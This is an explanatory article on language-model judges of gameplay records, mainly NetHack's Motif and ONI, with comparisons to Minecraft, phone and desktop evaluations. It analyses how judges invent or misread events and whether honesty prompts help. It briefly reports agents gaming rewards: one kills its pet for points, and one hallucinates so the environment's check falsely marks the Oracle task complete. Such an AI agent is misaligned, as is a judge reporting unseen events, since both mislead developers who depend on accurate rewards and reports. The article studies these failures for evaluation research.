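# Language models as judges of recorded gameplay: invented events, honesty instructions and checks against ground truth

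## What a gameplay judge does and how its report can be wrong

A gameplay judge is a language model that reads the record of a game and reports how well someone played it. The player is usually another program, called an agent. The record can include text messages, a log of moves, screenshots or video. Researchers use these judges to rank agents, work out why an agent failed, and produce the signal an agent learns from. These uses all depend on the judge reporting things that happened, but judges sometimes report a fight or a discovery that appears nowhere in the record.

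### What the judge receives and returns

A judge's answer can be a description of the play, a preference between two records, or a score, and many systems convert one of these into another. *PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,734 small independent video games, using a judge that first describes the play. The judge takes video of the play at one frame per second and lists events with their times, such as a rise in the score or entry into a new area. A fixed rule then converts the list into a level of progress from 0 (none) to 4 (game completed).

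In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) collected a model's preferences by showing it two captions at a time and asking which was the better sign of progress. A caption is a short text that describes what happened at one moment of play. The model could also abstain by answering "none".

Answers of either kind can feed reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over the whole game. The reward is often the game's own score, but Klissarov and colleagues instead trained a small reward model on the judge's preferences. The reward model gives each message a number, so the language model does not have to run while the agent plays. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) used the company's Gemini model to score an agent's attempts at tasks in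 3D worlds, and the agent learned from those scores.

The judge gets instructions along with the record. The system prompt, the standing text before the conversation, sets the model's role and manner. It may contain a truthfulness instruction, which asks the judge to be honest or truthful, or not to state what it does not know.

### NetHack and the trouble with scores

Much of the work on gameplay judges uses NetHack, a turn-based dungeon game from 1987 that runs in a text terminal. The player's hero has to descend through more than 50 levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor, escape with it and offer it to a god. A pet, such as a kitten or a little dog, accompanies the hero from the start. The game generates new levels each time and contains over 450 items and 580 types of monster. Experts who win usually take tens of thousands of turns. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and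 colleagues, 2020) turned the game into a testbed that gives a program the map, the hero's statistics, the inventory and the current message at every step. The messages are short English sentences about what has just happened, so they make convenient captions, but they appear on only about 10 to 20% of screens.

NetHack keeps a score, but the score doesn't always reflect how well someone played. Küttler and colleagues recommended it as a stand-in for progress because they thought winning was out of reach for learning agents, but they warned that expert players can win while keeping their score to a minimum. A high score can also come from play that few people would call good. Klissarov and colleagues found that an agent that learned from the score alone killed its own pet 99.4% of the time, which earns points and stops the pet from taking later kills from the hero. An agent that learned only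 from a language model's preferences reached a higher score and killed the pet 33.4% of the time, though with a margin of 25 percentage points either way.

In other cases, there is no usable score. The thousands of games in *PlaySuite* share no scoring system. Some goals are also hard to write as a formula. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that should negotiate in a "versatile" way.

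Human viewers can judge such goals, but the work is slow. *BEDD* (2023) is a dataset from a Minecraft competition whose judges each needed at least five hours' experience of the game and spent roughly 15 minutes on a questionnaire, watching pairs of videos and choosing the more successful player. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 adventure games, notes that earlier benchmarks built on screenshots relied on people to check progress by hand. Human judging is impractical for training, which needs far more comparisons. Klissarov and colleagues used 500,000 pairs of messages, and at a minute a pair one person would need more than 8,000 hours.

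### Where the practice came from

Kwon and colleagues used a language model in place of the reward function and presented the idea as new. Their prompt combined a description of the task, the user's objective, a text account of the episode, and a question asking whether the episode met the objective. A small hand-written program turned the answer into 0 or 1. Their games were very small. In the Ultimatum Game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the episode ends when the other accepts or refuses, which leaves a judge little room to invent anything. Klissarov and colleagues objected that full episodes of long games, such as NetHack, do not fit into the text a model can take in at once, which is one reason they used single messages instead.

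Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the wider practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and had models compare or grade the answers of chat assistants. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, but it also had weaknesses that matter for games. On ten mathematics questions, each tried with the two answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one example, it could solve the problem on its own but was misled by the answers it was judging. Adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced the failures to 3 of 20, but a gameplay judge seldom has anything like a reference solution.

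### A record with five entries

The following record is made up, though every message in it occurs in NetHack. Later sections return to it.

1. "You see here a jackal corpse."
2. "You hit the newt."
3. (no message)
4. "It's solid stone."
5. "You swap places with your kitten."

A user asks what the player did. The judge answers that the player killed the newt, picked up gold, walked into rock and changed places with the kitten.

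| Claim | Nearest entry | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Killed the newt | 2 | Misread event |
| Picked up gold | none | Invented event |
| Walked into rock | 4 | Supported |
| Changed places with the kitten | 5 | Supported |

A misread event is in the record, but the judge reports it with the wrong actor, object or outcome. Here the judge gets the player and the newt right but the outcome wrong, since NetHack has a separate message for a kill ("You kill the newt!"). An invented event matches nothing in the record. Picking up gold produces a message such as "$ - 3 gold pieces.", and none of the five entries resembles that. The judge's invented-event rate for this record is therefore one claim in four, because the misread newt does not count as invented.

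Only a reader who knows the game would see support for the claim about rock. Entry 4 reads "It's solid stone." The game shows this message when the hero bumps into a wall, but the words don't mention movement. In a sample answer that Klissarov and colleagues print, their judge, Llama 2, misread the same message as meaning that the player was standing on a stone floor.

The judge also left out the jackal corpse. This omission counts as a missed event only if the corpse matters to the question being asked. It matters if the question is whether there was food within reach, because heroes can eat corpses, but hardly matters if the question is whether the hero got any further.

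A judge can also report every entry correctly and still reach a poor verdict. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for agents. It counts an action as hallucinated when it comes from fabricated or misperceived information, while many other wrong actions come from ignorance or bad planning. Klissarov and colleagues' model, acting as a judge, overrated a real event. When they asked it to favour players who go down the dungeon, messages about swapping places with a pet kitten rose in the ranking, apparently because the model took the swap for a sign of swift movement.

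An invented event can change a judge's verdict without anyone noticing. Under the *PlaySuite* rule, a run reaches level 1 with two distinct interactions and level 2 with a rise in the score. The run recorded above is at level 1 because it contains a hit and a swap. Gold adds to the score in NetHack, so a judge that falsely reported gold and a higher score would raise the run to level 2, the threshold for one of the benchmark's two headline figures. Varghese and colleagues compared their judge with six human annotators on 60 videos. The judge's level was within one of the human's in 90.4% of comparisons, against 93.0% between two humans. By that measure, a judge that invented the gold would still count as agreeing, because its level would be only one too high.

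They also report Krippendorff's alpha, a stricter measure that corrects for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa does the same for two labellers. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.624 among the humans and 0.605 with the judge added, so the judge disagrees with people only slightly more than they disagree with one another. But alpha too measures agreement about levels here, not how often the judge invents events. The same limit applies to *MCU* (2023), a Minecraft framework whose automatic scoring agreed with human assessments 91.5% of the time on average.

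### Faithful to the record, true of the game

The table above compares the judge's claims with the record. Comparing them with the game itself may give different results. Zhang and colleagues describe the same distinction in research on text generation, where output can be unfaithful to the material the model received or to external, verifiable fact. For a gameplay judge, the external fact is the ground truth, which is what happened in the game, established independently of the judge from the game's own state or from human labels that someone has checked.

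If the newt died from a second blow a few turns after entry 5, "The player killed the newt" is true of the game but still unfaithful to the record, because the judge had no grounds for it and was right only by luck. A report that the player found no gold would be faithful to the five entries, but false of the game if the player picked some up on a screen that the record leaves out.

*CodeClash* (2025), a software engineering benchmark in which language models compete at games, gives a similar pair of examples in its instructions for detecting hallucinations. In one, a model states that the log shows a loss in game 6, although the model has seen only games 1 to 5. In the other, a model attributes the loss of game 7 to a collision with a wall, although the log records the loss without giving a cause. The robot may have hit the wall, which could only be checked against the game itself, but the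 log doesn't support the claim.

NetHack can show something false on the screen. In one task the agent has to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on both the task's reward and their judge's reward, and it almost never left the first level. It learned to kill a yellow mold, eat the corpse, hallucinate, and wait until some other monster looked like the Oracle, at which point the environment's own check marked the task complete. That error came from the check and not from a language model, but a judge that reported the Oracle would also have been wrong about the game, even though it had read the screen correctly.

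Someone who wants a long log condensed needs a report that is faithful to the record. So does a developer comparing two prompts for the same judge, because no prompt can recover what is missing from the record. Checking a report for faithfulness takes time, but it requires only the record.

A judge's claims must be true of the game itself when they are used to rank agents, explain losses or reward agents in training. Even a judge that is perfectly faithful to the record will rank agents wrongly if the record doesn't show what they did. A false explanation of a loss leads the developer to fix the wrong thing. Truth matters most for rewards, because training reinforces whatever behaviour is rewarded, including behaviour that only looks right on the screen.

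Letting the judge operate the game can make its report more accurate. In *FlashAdventure*, the judge is a model that has a list of each game's milestones and takes over from the final state once the agent has stopped, for instance to check whether a puzzle is solved. Its verdicts matched those of human judges in 94% of 300 episodes. This method requires a game that can resume where the agent stopped and a list of milestones written beforehand, and a judge that works from a recording has neither.

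## The NetHack judge that was told to be truthful

Motif's judge had no access to the game. Klissarov and colleagues showed it two NetHack messages at a time, mostly a sentence or two long, with nothing about what came before or after. Even so, they noticed that with some prompts the model described interactions that were not in the messages. They credit the wording of their system prompt, which asks for an honest and truthful judge, with helping to prevent this. The system prompt was only one of several things that could have kept the judge from inventing events, so how far to trust that claim depends on how the judge worked.

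### From ten million screens to 500,000 pairs

Klissarov and colleagues took an existing NetHack agent, a program that learns to raise its game score, trained it for a billion steps, and recorded 100 games after every 100 million. They repeated this ten times from different random starts, which produced about 10,000 games of very mixed skill and about ten million observations. Each observation contains the screen, the hero's statistics and any message, but not the key that the agent pressed, and the judge gets only the message.

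All the paper's experiments use the same 500,000 pairs of observations, drawn at random, and only the judge's labels change. In roughly 5 to 10% of pairs, the two messages are identical, for instance because both are empty. These pairs are labeled "none" without calling the model.

That share is oddly low. If only 10 to 20% of screens carry a message, two screens drawn at random should both lack one 64 to 81% of the time. Most of the screens without messages may have been removed before pairing, but the paper describes no such step, so it is unclear how often the judge was given an empty message. This matters because an empty message is the simplest test for invention, since any event the judge reports from it must be invented.

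### From a pair of messages to a label

The judge was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with no extra training on NetHack. The authors first asked it about the game, and its answer was long and largely correct. Another model's answer to the same question, from FLAN-T5 XXL, described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

For each pair, the request to Llama 2 has three parts:

1. State what you know about NetHack, including the goal of the game.
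2. Analyse what each message means, "strictly using information from the descriptions" and your knowledge of NetHack, and compare the two.
3. Declare which message is more likely to mean progress towards the goal, by answering 1, 2 or none.

The default version also tells the judge to favour agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. It asks the judge to write out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting.

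The authors set the temperature to 0.1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at 0.1 a model nearly always picks the most likely one. The two printed answers, discussed below, open with the same three sentences. A low temperature makes a judge more consistent but not more accurate. If the most likely reading of a message is wrong, the judge will probably repeat the mistake across many pairs.

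The script then searches the answer for the verdict using a regular expression, a rule for finding a pattern in text. If it finds none, it continues the conversation with "So, which one is the best?" and lists the permitted answers again. After a second failure, it drops the pair. Klissarov and colleagues report an overall response rate of around 90% for most versions of the prompt. If that figure includes the retries, as "overall" suggests, about 50,000 of the 500,000 pairs produced no usable verdict.

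Unlike a dropped pair, a pair that the judge labels "none" stays in the data and counts as a tie in the reward model's training. The paper includes this option because a judge that can decline when it is uncertain makes fewer mistaken choices. But the default request sets no condition for answering "none", so the label can mean that the two messages are equally good, that neither is any good, or that the judge can't tell.

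The regular expression matches only the verdict. An invented event would appear in the analysis, which the procedure never checks and does not use after finding the label. A judge could therefore invent an event in every answer and still have a perfect response rate.

### What the system prompt asks for

The three-sentence system prompt gives the model the role of a "helpful and honest judge of good gameplaying and progress" in NetHack. It tells the model to be as helpful as possible "while being truthful", and not to "share false information" if it doesn't know the answer to a question.

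None of these sentences mentions the messages. The instruction to stay within them is in the request, in the words "strictly using information from the descriptions". The request also includes a reminder that a description may be empty, which warns the model that there may be nothing to report. If the finished judge rarely invented anything, either the instruction or the reminder could be as responsible as the system prompt.

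The request also limits the judge less than "strictly" suggests, because it lets the judge use its knowledge of NetHack as well. The judge needs that knowledge to understand terse messages such as "It's solid stone." But the knowledge also covers what usually happens in the game, such as heroes killing newts and picking up gold, and the request doesn't instruct the judge to separate these common events from what happened in the recorded game.

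The last sentence of the system prompt covers questions to which the model doesn't know the answer, so it can only help when the model recognises that it doesn't know, not when it is confidently wrong.

Klissarov and colleagues adapted their system prompt from the default one for Llama 2's chat version, keeping it in line with the model's role as an assistant while tailoring it to the evaluation of NetHack play. They don't print the default or mark what they changed, so their account does not separate the honesty wording from the other edits. If the default already asked for honesty, the wording they carried over cannot explain an improvement on the default, which would have to come from the new role or from whatever they removed.

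### One sentence in an appendix

In a single sentence in Appendix B, Klissarov and colleagues report that this wording helped the model focus on the messages actually in its prompt instead of "hallucinating non-existent interactions", which they had seen some prompts cause.

The authors were likely to notice invented events, because anyone who develops a prompt reads many answers, and an interaction that appears in neither of two short messages is easy to spot. The sentence is reasonable evidence that Llama 2 invented events under some prompts, and that the authors saw fewer inventions under the prompt they kept.

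It is much weaker evidence about the cause. The authors don't identify the prompts that led to invention, or say whether those prompts differed in the system prompt, the request or both. They also don't print an example of an invented interaction. The only model answer they call a hallucination is FLAN-T5's remark about the first-person shooter, a false statement about NetHack by a different model that had no record to read.

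The paper does not count invented events under any prompt. It does not compare the judge's output on the same pairs with and without the honesty wording, and no experiment changes only the system prompt. Other experiments vary factors including the model's size, the goal it should favour, the hints about good play and the wording of the request, but they all measure how the trained agents then played, not whether the judge's analyses were accurate.

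A reworded version of the request is the closest thing to a test of truthfulness. It asks for "factual information" from the messages and a comment on uncertainty, and it allows "none" only when uncertainty is high. But it also changes other wording, and the paper uses it to test whether agents behave differently, which is a question about rewards rather than truthfulness.

The released code doesn't fill the gap. In its README, Klissarov and colleagues list eight sets of labels, with file names that record the model size, the goal and the version of the request, but not the system prompt. The README describes the judge's preferences but doesn't mention the analyses that led to them, and preferences alone can't show whether the judge invented anything. *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a post by D'Oro, one of Motif's two lead authors, also discusses the effect of wording,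 but only on what the agent learned to do.

The missing comparison would have needed little computing. According to the README, the 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 72 GPU hours to label 100,000 pairs. At that rate, judging 1,000 pairs under each of two system prompts would take about an hour and a half of GPU time, or about 11 minutes on the recommended eight-GPU machine. Reading the 2,000 analyses would take longer, about 33 hours at a minute each. Repeating the comparison without the word "strictly" and the phrase that follows it would double the work, but would show which of the two instructions made the difference.

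As it stands, the claim is a good reason to try the wording and no basis for expecting an improvement of any particular size.

### Two answers from the finished judge

Klissarov and colleagues print two of the judge's answers in full. Both come from Llama 2 70B with the default prompt, the configuration used in the main experiments, so the truthfulness instruction was presumably in place.

In one answer, the judge compares "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." and chooses the first. Its analysis correctly notes that the message mentions "a staircase up", but then treats the staircase as a chance to go deeper into the dungeon, when a staircase up leads the other way. Under the classes used for the five-entry record, this is a misread event, because the staircase is in the message but the judge is wrong about where it leads.

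The paper presents this answer as an example of good sense. It says that the model connects the staircase with progress and looks ahead to what may follow, but it doesn't mention the direction. The choice may still be right, since a helmet is more useful to the hero than the sight of solid stone. Length may also have played a part, because the paper notes elsewhere that the model tends to prefer longer messages, and this one is much longer than the other. The label is "1" whatever the reason for the choice, so someone who sees only the label would not suspect a mistake.

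The judge's reasons also follow the prompt closely. The default prompt lists killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs as signs of good play. The judge connects the staircase with descending, and the helmet with killing monsters and collecting treasure. It faults the other message for offering no information about any of these. The prompt's mention of stairs may have led the judge to report a staircase. One answer can't establish that, but it is a reason to compare a judge's mistakes with the examples in its instructions.

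The other printed answer compares an empty message with "It's solid stone.", the same pair as entries 3 and 4 of the five-entry record. The judge misreads an event in this answer too, mistaking the stone for a floor, as mentioned earlier.

The judge handles the empty message well. It reports that the description is empty and gives no information about the state of the game, and it invents no events. It then answers "none", which is sensible for a pair that contains no progress. It also lists what it would need for a better judgement, such as the player's surroundings and inventory. If the system prompt worked as claimed, answers should look like this one.

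Neither answer contains an invented event, but each contains a misread one. This is consistent with the claim in Appendix B, which covers invention but not misreading. It is also consistent with a judge that invents events fairly often. The authors chose these two answers as illustrations, and even if they had been drawn at random, finding no invention in either would be compatible at the usual 95% level with a judge that invents something in up to 78% of its answers.

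The instruction not to share false information did not prevent the two misreadings, apparently because the judge did not detect the errors. It presented both with little doubt, writing, for example, that the stone message "means that the player is currently standing on a solid stone floor".

Mistakes like these could affect the rewards, but the published material isn't enough to trace them. When the authors told the judge to favour agents that collect gold, "It's solid stone." was among the messages that rose most in the reward model's ranking, next to messages about gold pieces and the sound of someone counting money. That message appears when an agent bumps into rock, which brings no gold. The judge may have misread it again, or the ranking may simply be noisy. The analyses might show which, but the paper prints only the ranked messages.

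### The same system prompt in ONI

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) reused Motif's system prompt word for word. In its system, ONI, a language model labels messages the agent has just encountered during training, rather than messages from a stock of recorded games. With Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and much smaller model than Motif's, ONI labels about 810,000 messages in a training run of 19 to 20 hours.

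ONI comes in three variants. One has the judge compare pairs of messages, using the same request as Motif. The other two show the judge a single message and ask whether it is helpful for making progress. All three use the system prompt that calls for an honest and truthful judge, so the experiments include no comparison without it. Mikael Henaff and Amy Zhang worked on both Motif and ONI. The reuse therefore shows that people who knew the prompt well were content to keep it, but it is not an independent test of the prompt.

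The request for single messages, on the other hand, differs from Motif's in several ways that could affect how often a judge invents events.

| Part of the request | Motif, default (also ONI with pairs) | Motif, reworded | ONI, single message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted basis for the analysis | The messages and knowledge of NetHack, "strictly" | Facts from the messages and knowledge of NetHack, "strictly" | Knowledge of NetHack, with no stated limit to the message |
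| Uncertainty | Not mentioned | The judge must comment on it | Not mentioned |
| Abstention | "None", without conditions | "None", under high uncertainty | No such option |
| Worked examples | None | None | Four |

The prompt omits the phrase that confined Motif's judge to the descriptions. It also removes the option to abstain by giving neutral or mildly useful messages the same label as unhelpful ones. One of the four worked examples labels "You hear someone counting money." as extremely helpful, on the grounds that it indicates the player is close to a source of gold. That may be a fair guess about the game, but a judge that copies the example will report nearby gold that it has not seen.

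These changes should do little harm if the system prompt alone keeps a judge to the record, but ONI's judge should invent more events if the phrase in Motif's request did most to prevent them. Comparing the two requests on the same messages could show which is true, but Zheng and colleagues evaluate ONI by how its agents play and give no count of invented events. *MaestroMotif* (2025), later NetHack work with the same first author as Motif, also turns a language model's feedback into rewards, one for each skill the agent should learn. Its abstract reports better performance and usability than earlier approaches.

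The agents' results can't replace the missing count. The ONI team also reran Motif with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and found no significant difference in the agents' performance on either of the two tasks they tried. The two models may have read the messages equally well, or one may have misread or invented more than the other without making its agents play worse.

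## Preparing the record, and why judges report events that are not in it

A judge that reads one NetHack message at a time has to guess at much of what it is asked to explain, and it will sometimes invent events when it does. Developers can change the record before the judge reads it, so it helps to know which features lead to which mistakes.

Four evaluations, two of games, one of phone tasks and one of desktop computer tasks, are relevant to why judges report events that are not in the record. All four compare a model's output with people's, but they score verdicts, labels or bug reports, and none was designed to count invented events. The evidence for most of the likely causes is therefore indirect.

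### Thin entries and a demand for analysis

A request to analyse an event calls for several sentences, but a message such as "You hit the newt." contains only enough information for one. A model that has learned to write full answers can add details that are not in the record, such as how the fight ended. An empty message contains no information, so Motif's request included a warning that a message might be empty.

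*MCU* requires far more analysis from its Minecraft evaluator than Motif does from its judge. For each task, OpenAI's GPT-4o first writes criteria under six headings: task progress, action control, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creative attempts. It then views every 30th frame of a gameplay video and fills in a form with space for evidence and a score under each heading. A clip of an agent walking up to a sheep may contain no errors or creative attempts, but the form still has space for both. The prompt does allow a score of 0 where the agent did nothing relevant.

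The judge's scores matched people's less closely under those headings. Across 227 human ratings, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.78 for task progress, 0.68 for recognising errors and 0.63 for creativity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Inventing attempts to fill empty headings would produce this pattern, but so would a vague criterion. People also agreed less with one another about creativity (0.69) than about progress (0.83), so vagueness may explain most of the gap.

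A second test in the same paper leaves out the most informative cases. Twenty experienced players compared pairs of videos, drawn from 500 recordings of 60 tasks, and could answer that one was better, that the two tied, or that both were bad. The paper tests its judge only on the 236 pairs with a clear winner. This excludes pairs in which neither agent did anything, where a judge could prefer one only by inventing a difference. The 91.5% agreement reported for *MCU* on this filtered set is the average of six F1 scores, one for each heading. F1 combines how often the judge's picks are right with how many of the right answers it finds.

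The judge should receive fewer empty entries, and short entries should include more context. Ordinary code can label an empty entry without calling the model. If an empty entry has to stay, for instance to keep the timing right, "no message appeared" is better than a blank, because a blank could also mean that the logging failed. Context for a short entry can come from the entries on either side, or from the hero's position and inventory.

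### Knowledge of how the game usually goes

When a record shows the player hitting a newt but not the outcome, the newt's death is the most likely continuation for a model trained on a lot of text about NetHack, and the model may report that the newt died.

The clearest example comes from phone tasks. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs by four agents on 289 tasks in 68 Android apps. One task was to create a note with a given name and text. The agent typed both but never saved the note, so the file did not exist. The name and text were visible in the editor, and judges marked the task complete. The paper classes this as accepting partial completion. The judges also seem to have inferred a save that never happened, since people who type out a note usually save it.

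In *MCU*, the Minecraft work, one line of the judge's prompt may guard against the same mistake. Agents start with the materials for their task, and the prompt tells the judge not to count these as progress. In normal play, someone holding a diamond pickaxe has usually mined the diamonds and made the tool, so a judge that assumed normal play would credit the agent with both. *MCU* doesn't report whether judges made this mistake.

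Recording the state of the game after each action can fill such gaps. The five-entry record might then look like the table below. Like the original record, the added columns are invented, but NetHack does keep all these figures.

| Step | Key pressed | Message | Hero moved | Gold | Experience points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | "You see here a jackal corpse." | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | East | "You hit the newt." | No | 0 | 1 |
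| 3 | Search | No message appeared | No | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | North | "It's solid stone." | No | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | West | "You swap places with your kitten." | Yes | 0 | 1 |

Gold stays at 0, so the hero picked none up. Killing the newt would have added experience, and experience did not rise, so the hero did not kill it. In step 4 the hero tried to go north and stayed put, which makes it much harder to mistake the stone for floor. Developers have to record the keypresses while the game is running, because recordings like Motif's don't include them. A column of zeros also helps only if the model uses it, which needs to be tested.

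### Questions that take an event for granted

The question "How did the player defeat the guard?" assumes that the player defeated a guard. If the record contains no guard, the judge should reject the question, but a description of a fight fits the wording best. A direct test would ask the same judge about the same record, using some questions with true assumptions and some with false ones. None of the four evaluations does this, though one has a similarly leading prompt.

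In that evaluation, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as opening a file or adding a slide, and had people and models judge agents' runs one step at a time. For each step, the judge named the subgoals the agent was working towards, then answered yes or no to whether each was feasible, whether the step made progress on it and whether the step completed it.

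The human annotators could answer that a step served no subgoal. The model was instead instructed to give at least one subgoal for each step "where possible". Its prompt also includes a sample answer with three steps, all marked as feasible and as making progress. The human annotators labelled 15.3% of the targeted subgoals as not feasible and about 40% of steps as making no progress.

The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at its highest reasoning setting. The table gives its macro-F1 scores next to those of a second human. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for each possible answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

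| Label for each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second human |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Made progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Completed | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The completion score is slightly inflated because each label is scored only when the labels before it were right, which excludes steps where the judge had already made a mistake.

The judge answered "feasible" too often. It answered "not feasible" 9.7% of the time with reasoning switched off and 5.1% at the highest setting, so it was further from the human figure with more reasoning. A leading prompt could produce this result, but the paper doesn't compare it with a neutral one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is hard to judge because an option that seems to be missing may be in a menu the agent hasn't opened. The judge's knowledge of what software normally offers could also bias it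 towards "feasible".

These mistakes had little effect on the judge's accuracy about final outcomes. In 94.1% of cases, the same judge was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the run, compared with 95.6% for the second human. A developer who checked only the outcomes would conclude that the judge understood the run, even though it was often wrong about which steps had helped.

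It is safer to ask the judge first what happened at each step, and to ask how the guard lost only if one of the steps includes the defeat. A file name or heading such as "guard defeated" also implies that the guard lost, so the record has to be prepared as carefully as the question. Telling the judge that it may decline to answer gives it an alternative to accepting any assumption that remains.

### Long logs with several speakers

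In a long log, the same names and places recur and relevant entries may be far apart, so a judge can assign an action to the wrong character or the wrong time. In most of these mistakes, the judge has misread an event that is in the log. But if the user asks about one character and the judge credits that character with something another one did, the answer describes an action the character never took.

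Jin, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Bug Detection in LLM-Powered Text-Based Games Using LLMs*, used GPT-4 to look for bugs in logs that make this confusion likely. The logs came from 28 people playing DejaBoom!, a text mystery in which the player has to find and disarm a bomb. The bomb explodes after 30 steps, the village resets, and the player tries again, so a long log contains many of the same scenes and conversations several times. GPT-4 also writes the game's text as people play, and the bugs the researchers wanted to find included places where the game's characters depart from the designer's plan, as they sometimes do.

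The raw logs mix the story with timestamps, settings and a second copy of each scene. Jin and colleagues removed this material and tagged each remaining line as coming from the player, the game world or a named character. Each step has two numbers, one for its place in the current round and one for its place in the whole session. For example, step 15 of the second round is step 45 of the session.

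In one line of the sample log, a player meets a woman in the street and types that they "move past her to the town". The game treats the sentence as speech, so the cleaned entry lists no action and still gives the street as the location. Without the action and location fields, a judge could easily report a walk into town that never happened.

GPT-4 read the cleaned log two steps at a time, because three exceeded its limit. It also received 60 worked examples and the designer's plan, which divides the game into 20 scenes. For every step, it wrote a one-sentence synopsis and matched the step to a scene. Each new section of the log came with a list of the scenes completed so far. The list gives the model context that the two steps lack, but if GPT-4 wrongly marks a scene as complete, the list presents that mistake as fact for the rest of the log, much as the leading question did with the guard's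 defeat.

A short script then checked that no scene came before one that had to precede it. This check is easy to run and catches some errors of order, but it can't catch an invented event in a plausible place. If the model reports the next scene in the plan as complete when the player has only talked about it, the order is still correct. The script can also miss small slips. In one of the printed worked examples, the entry for step 18, where a character sets the player a riddle, lists that scene as completed at step 17. The researchers also compared synopses with the logs by hand, but their description of this check doesn't include how many mistakes they found.

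The method flagged scenes that under 20% of players completed, or that fewer than half as many completed as had completed the scene before. GPT-4 then grouped the synopses for those scenes to show what had gone wrong. Players had reported seven bugs in a survey. The seven flagged scenes led to five of them, and the researchers found the other two by examining more scenes. Survey answers corroborated five of the seven flagged scenes, while the remaining two involved a character players had complained about only in general terms. This is good evidence that the method finds real bugs, but weaker evidence about false reports. Players don't notice or remember every bug, so a report that matches no complaint could be invented or could describe a real bug that no player mentioned.

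The designer's plan made a large difference to the output. Without it, GPT-4 made up 400 names of its own for parts of the game. Without the fixed form of summary as well, it made up 661. Many of these overlapped, and some were useless, such as an attempt to sit on a bench that didn't exist. But a plan also sets out what should happen next, which could lead the judge to fill gaps with the expected scene. The comparison counts names, not false synopses, so it doesn't show whether that happened. Every version kept the tags and step numbers, so their effect is unknown too.

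In its final design, *OSWorld-Pro* gives the judge the whole run in a single request, with numbered steps and up to hundreds of screenshots. Only the GPT-5.6 models could accept requests of that size. The first design asked about every combination of step and subgoal separately, which took roughly 500 questions for an average run. The second went through the steps in order and reminded the judge of its earlier answers. The paper gives no accuracy figures for these two designs, so it remains unclear whether short sections or one long record works better.

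It is easy to number the steps in a game log, name the source of each line and replace "he" or "she" with the full name. Cleaning the log may remove a line that looks like clutter but is the only evidence of an event, so the original should stay available for checking.

### Screenshots and video

A judge working from images may misperceive what a frame shows, or may have to infer an event that fell between two frames. With a fixed budget, adding frames shortens the gaps between them but reduces the detail in each, which makes misperception more likely.

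Wang, Gu and colleagues measured this trade-off on phone tasks. Nine graduate students had labelled 931 runs as successes or failures, with two to four students labelling each run. Two students labelling the same run agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The table shows how often a simple judge, using either GPT-5-mini or Qwen2.5-VL-72B (an open-weight model from Alibaba), gave the same label as the students. The four settings involve roughly the same total amount of image.

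| Most screenshots per run | Share of full resolution | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

Both extremes did worse than the middle. The choice of which moments to show made little difference. With only eight screenshots per run, accuracy was 89.6% when they were evenly spaced and 89.3% when the method favoured informative actions, such as typing or switching apps.

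That result may not carry over to games. A phone usually waits for the next tap, and the agents' records contain a screenshot for every step. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots. A game keeps moving between sampled frames. At 20 to 30 frames a second, the one-in-30 sampling in *MCU* leaves an image every 1 to 1.5 seconds, so a blow, a fall or a brief message can begin and end between images. The judge in *PlaySuite* samples at a similar rate. Adding frames around changes in score, health or inventory would make sense for games that expose those values.

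The Minecraft results also vary by task. On the pairs with a clear winner, GPT-4o had an F1 of 100 for both survival and exploration, 85 for building, 73 for mining and 62 for crafting. Crafting often depends on small items in a menu, and the paper attributes the lower score to such details. Two open models scored higher on crafting, MiniCPM with 80 and JarvisVLA with 73, although both were well behind GPT-4o on average. A developer should therefore test a judge on the kind of event that matters rather than rely on an overall score.

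Across six judging methods and five models, accuracy on the phone tasks ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The simple judge scored highest, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. To see what went wrong, Wang, Gu and colleagues examined runs that at least four of five selected methods misjudged with the same model. GPT-5-mini had 48 such runs, and in 30 of them it rejected a real success. The most common reason, in 12 cases, was relying too much on the last screenshot. In one of these, the agent created a folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges overlooked the earlier evidence, which counts as a missed event in the terms used for the five-entry record.

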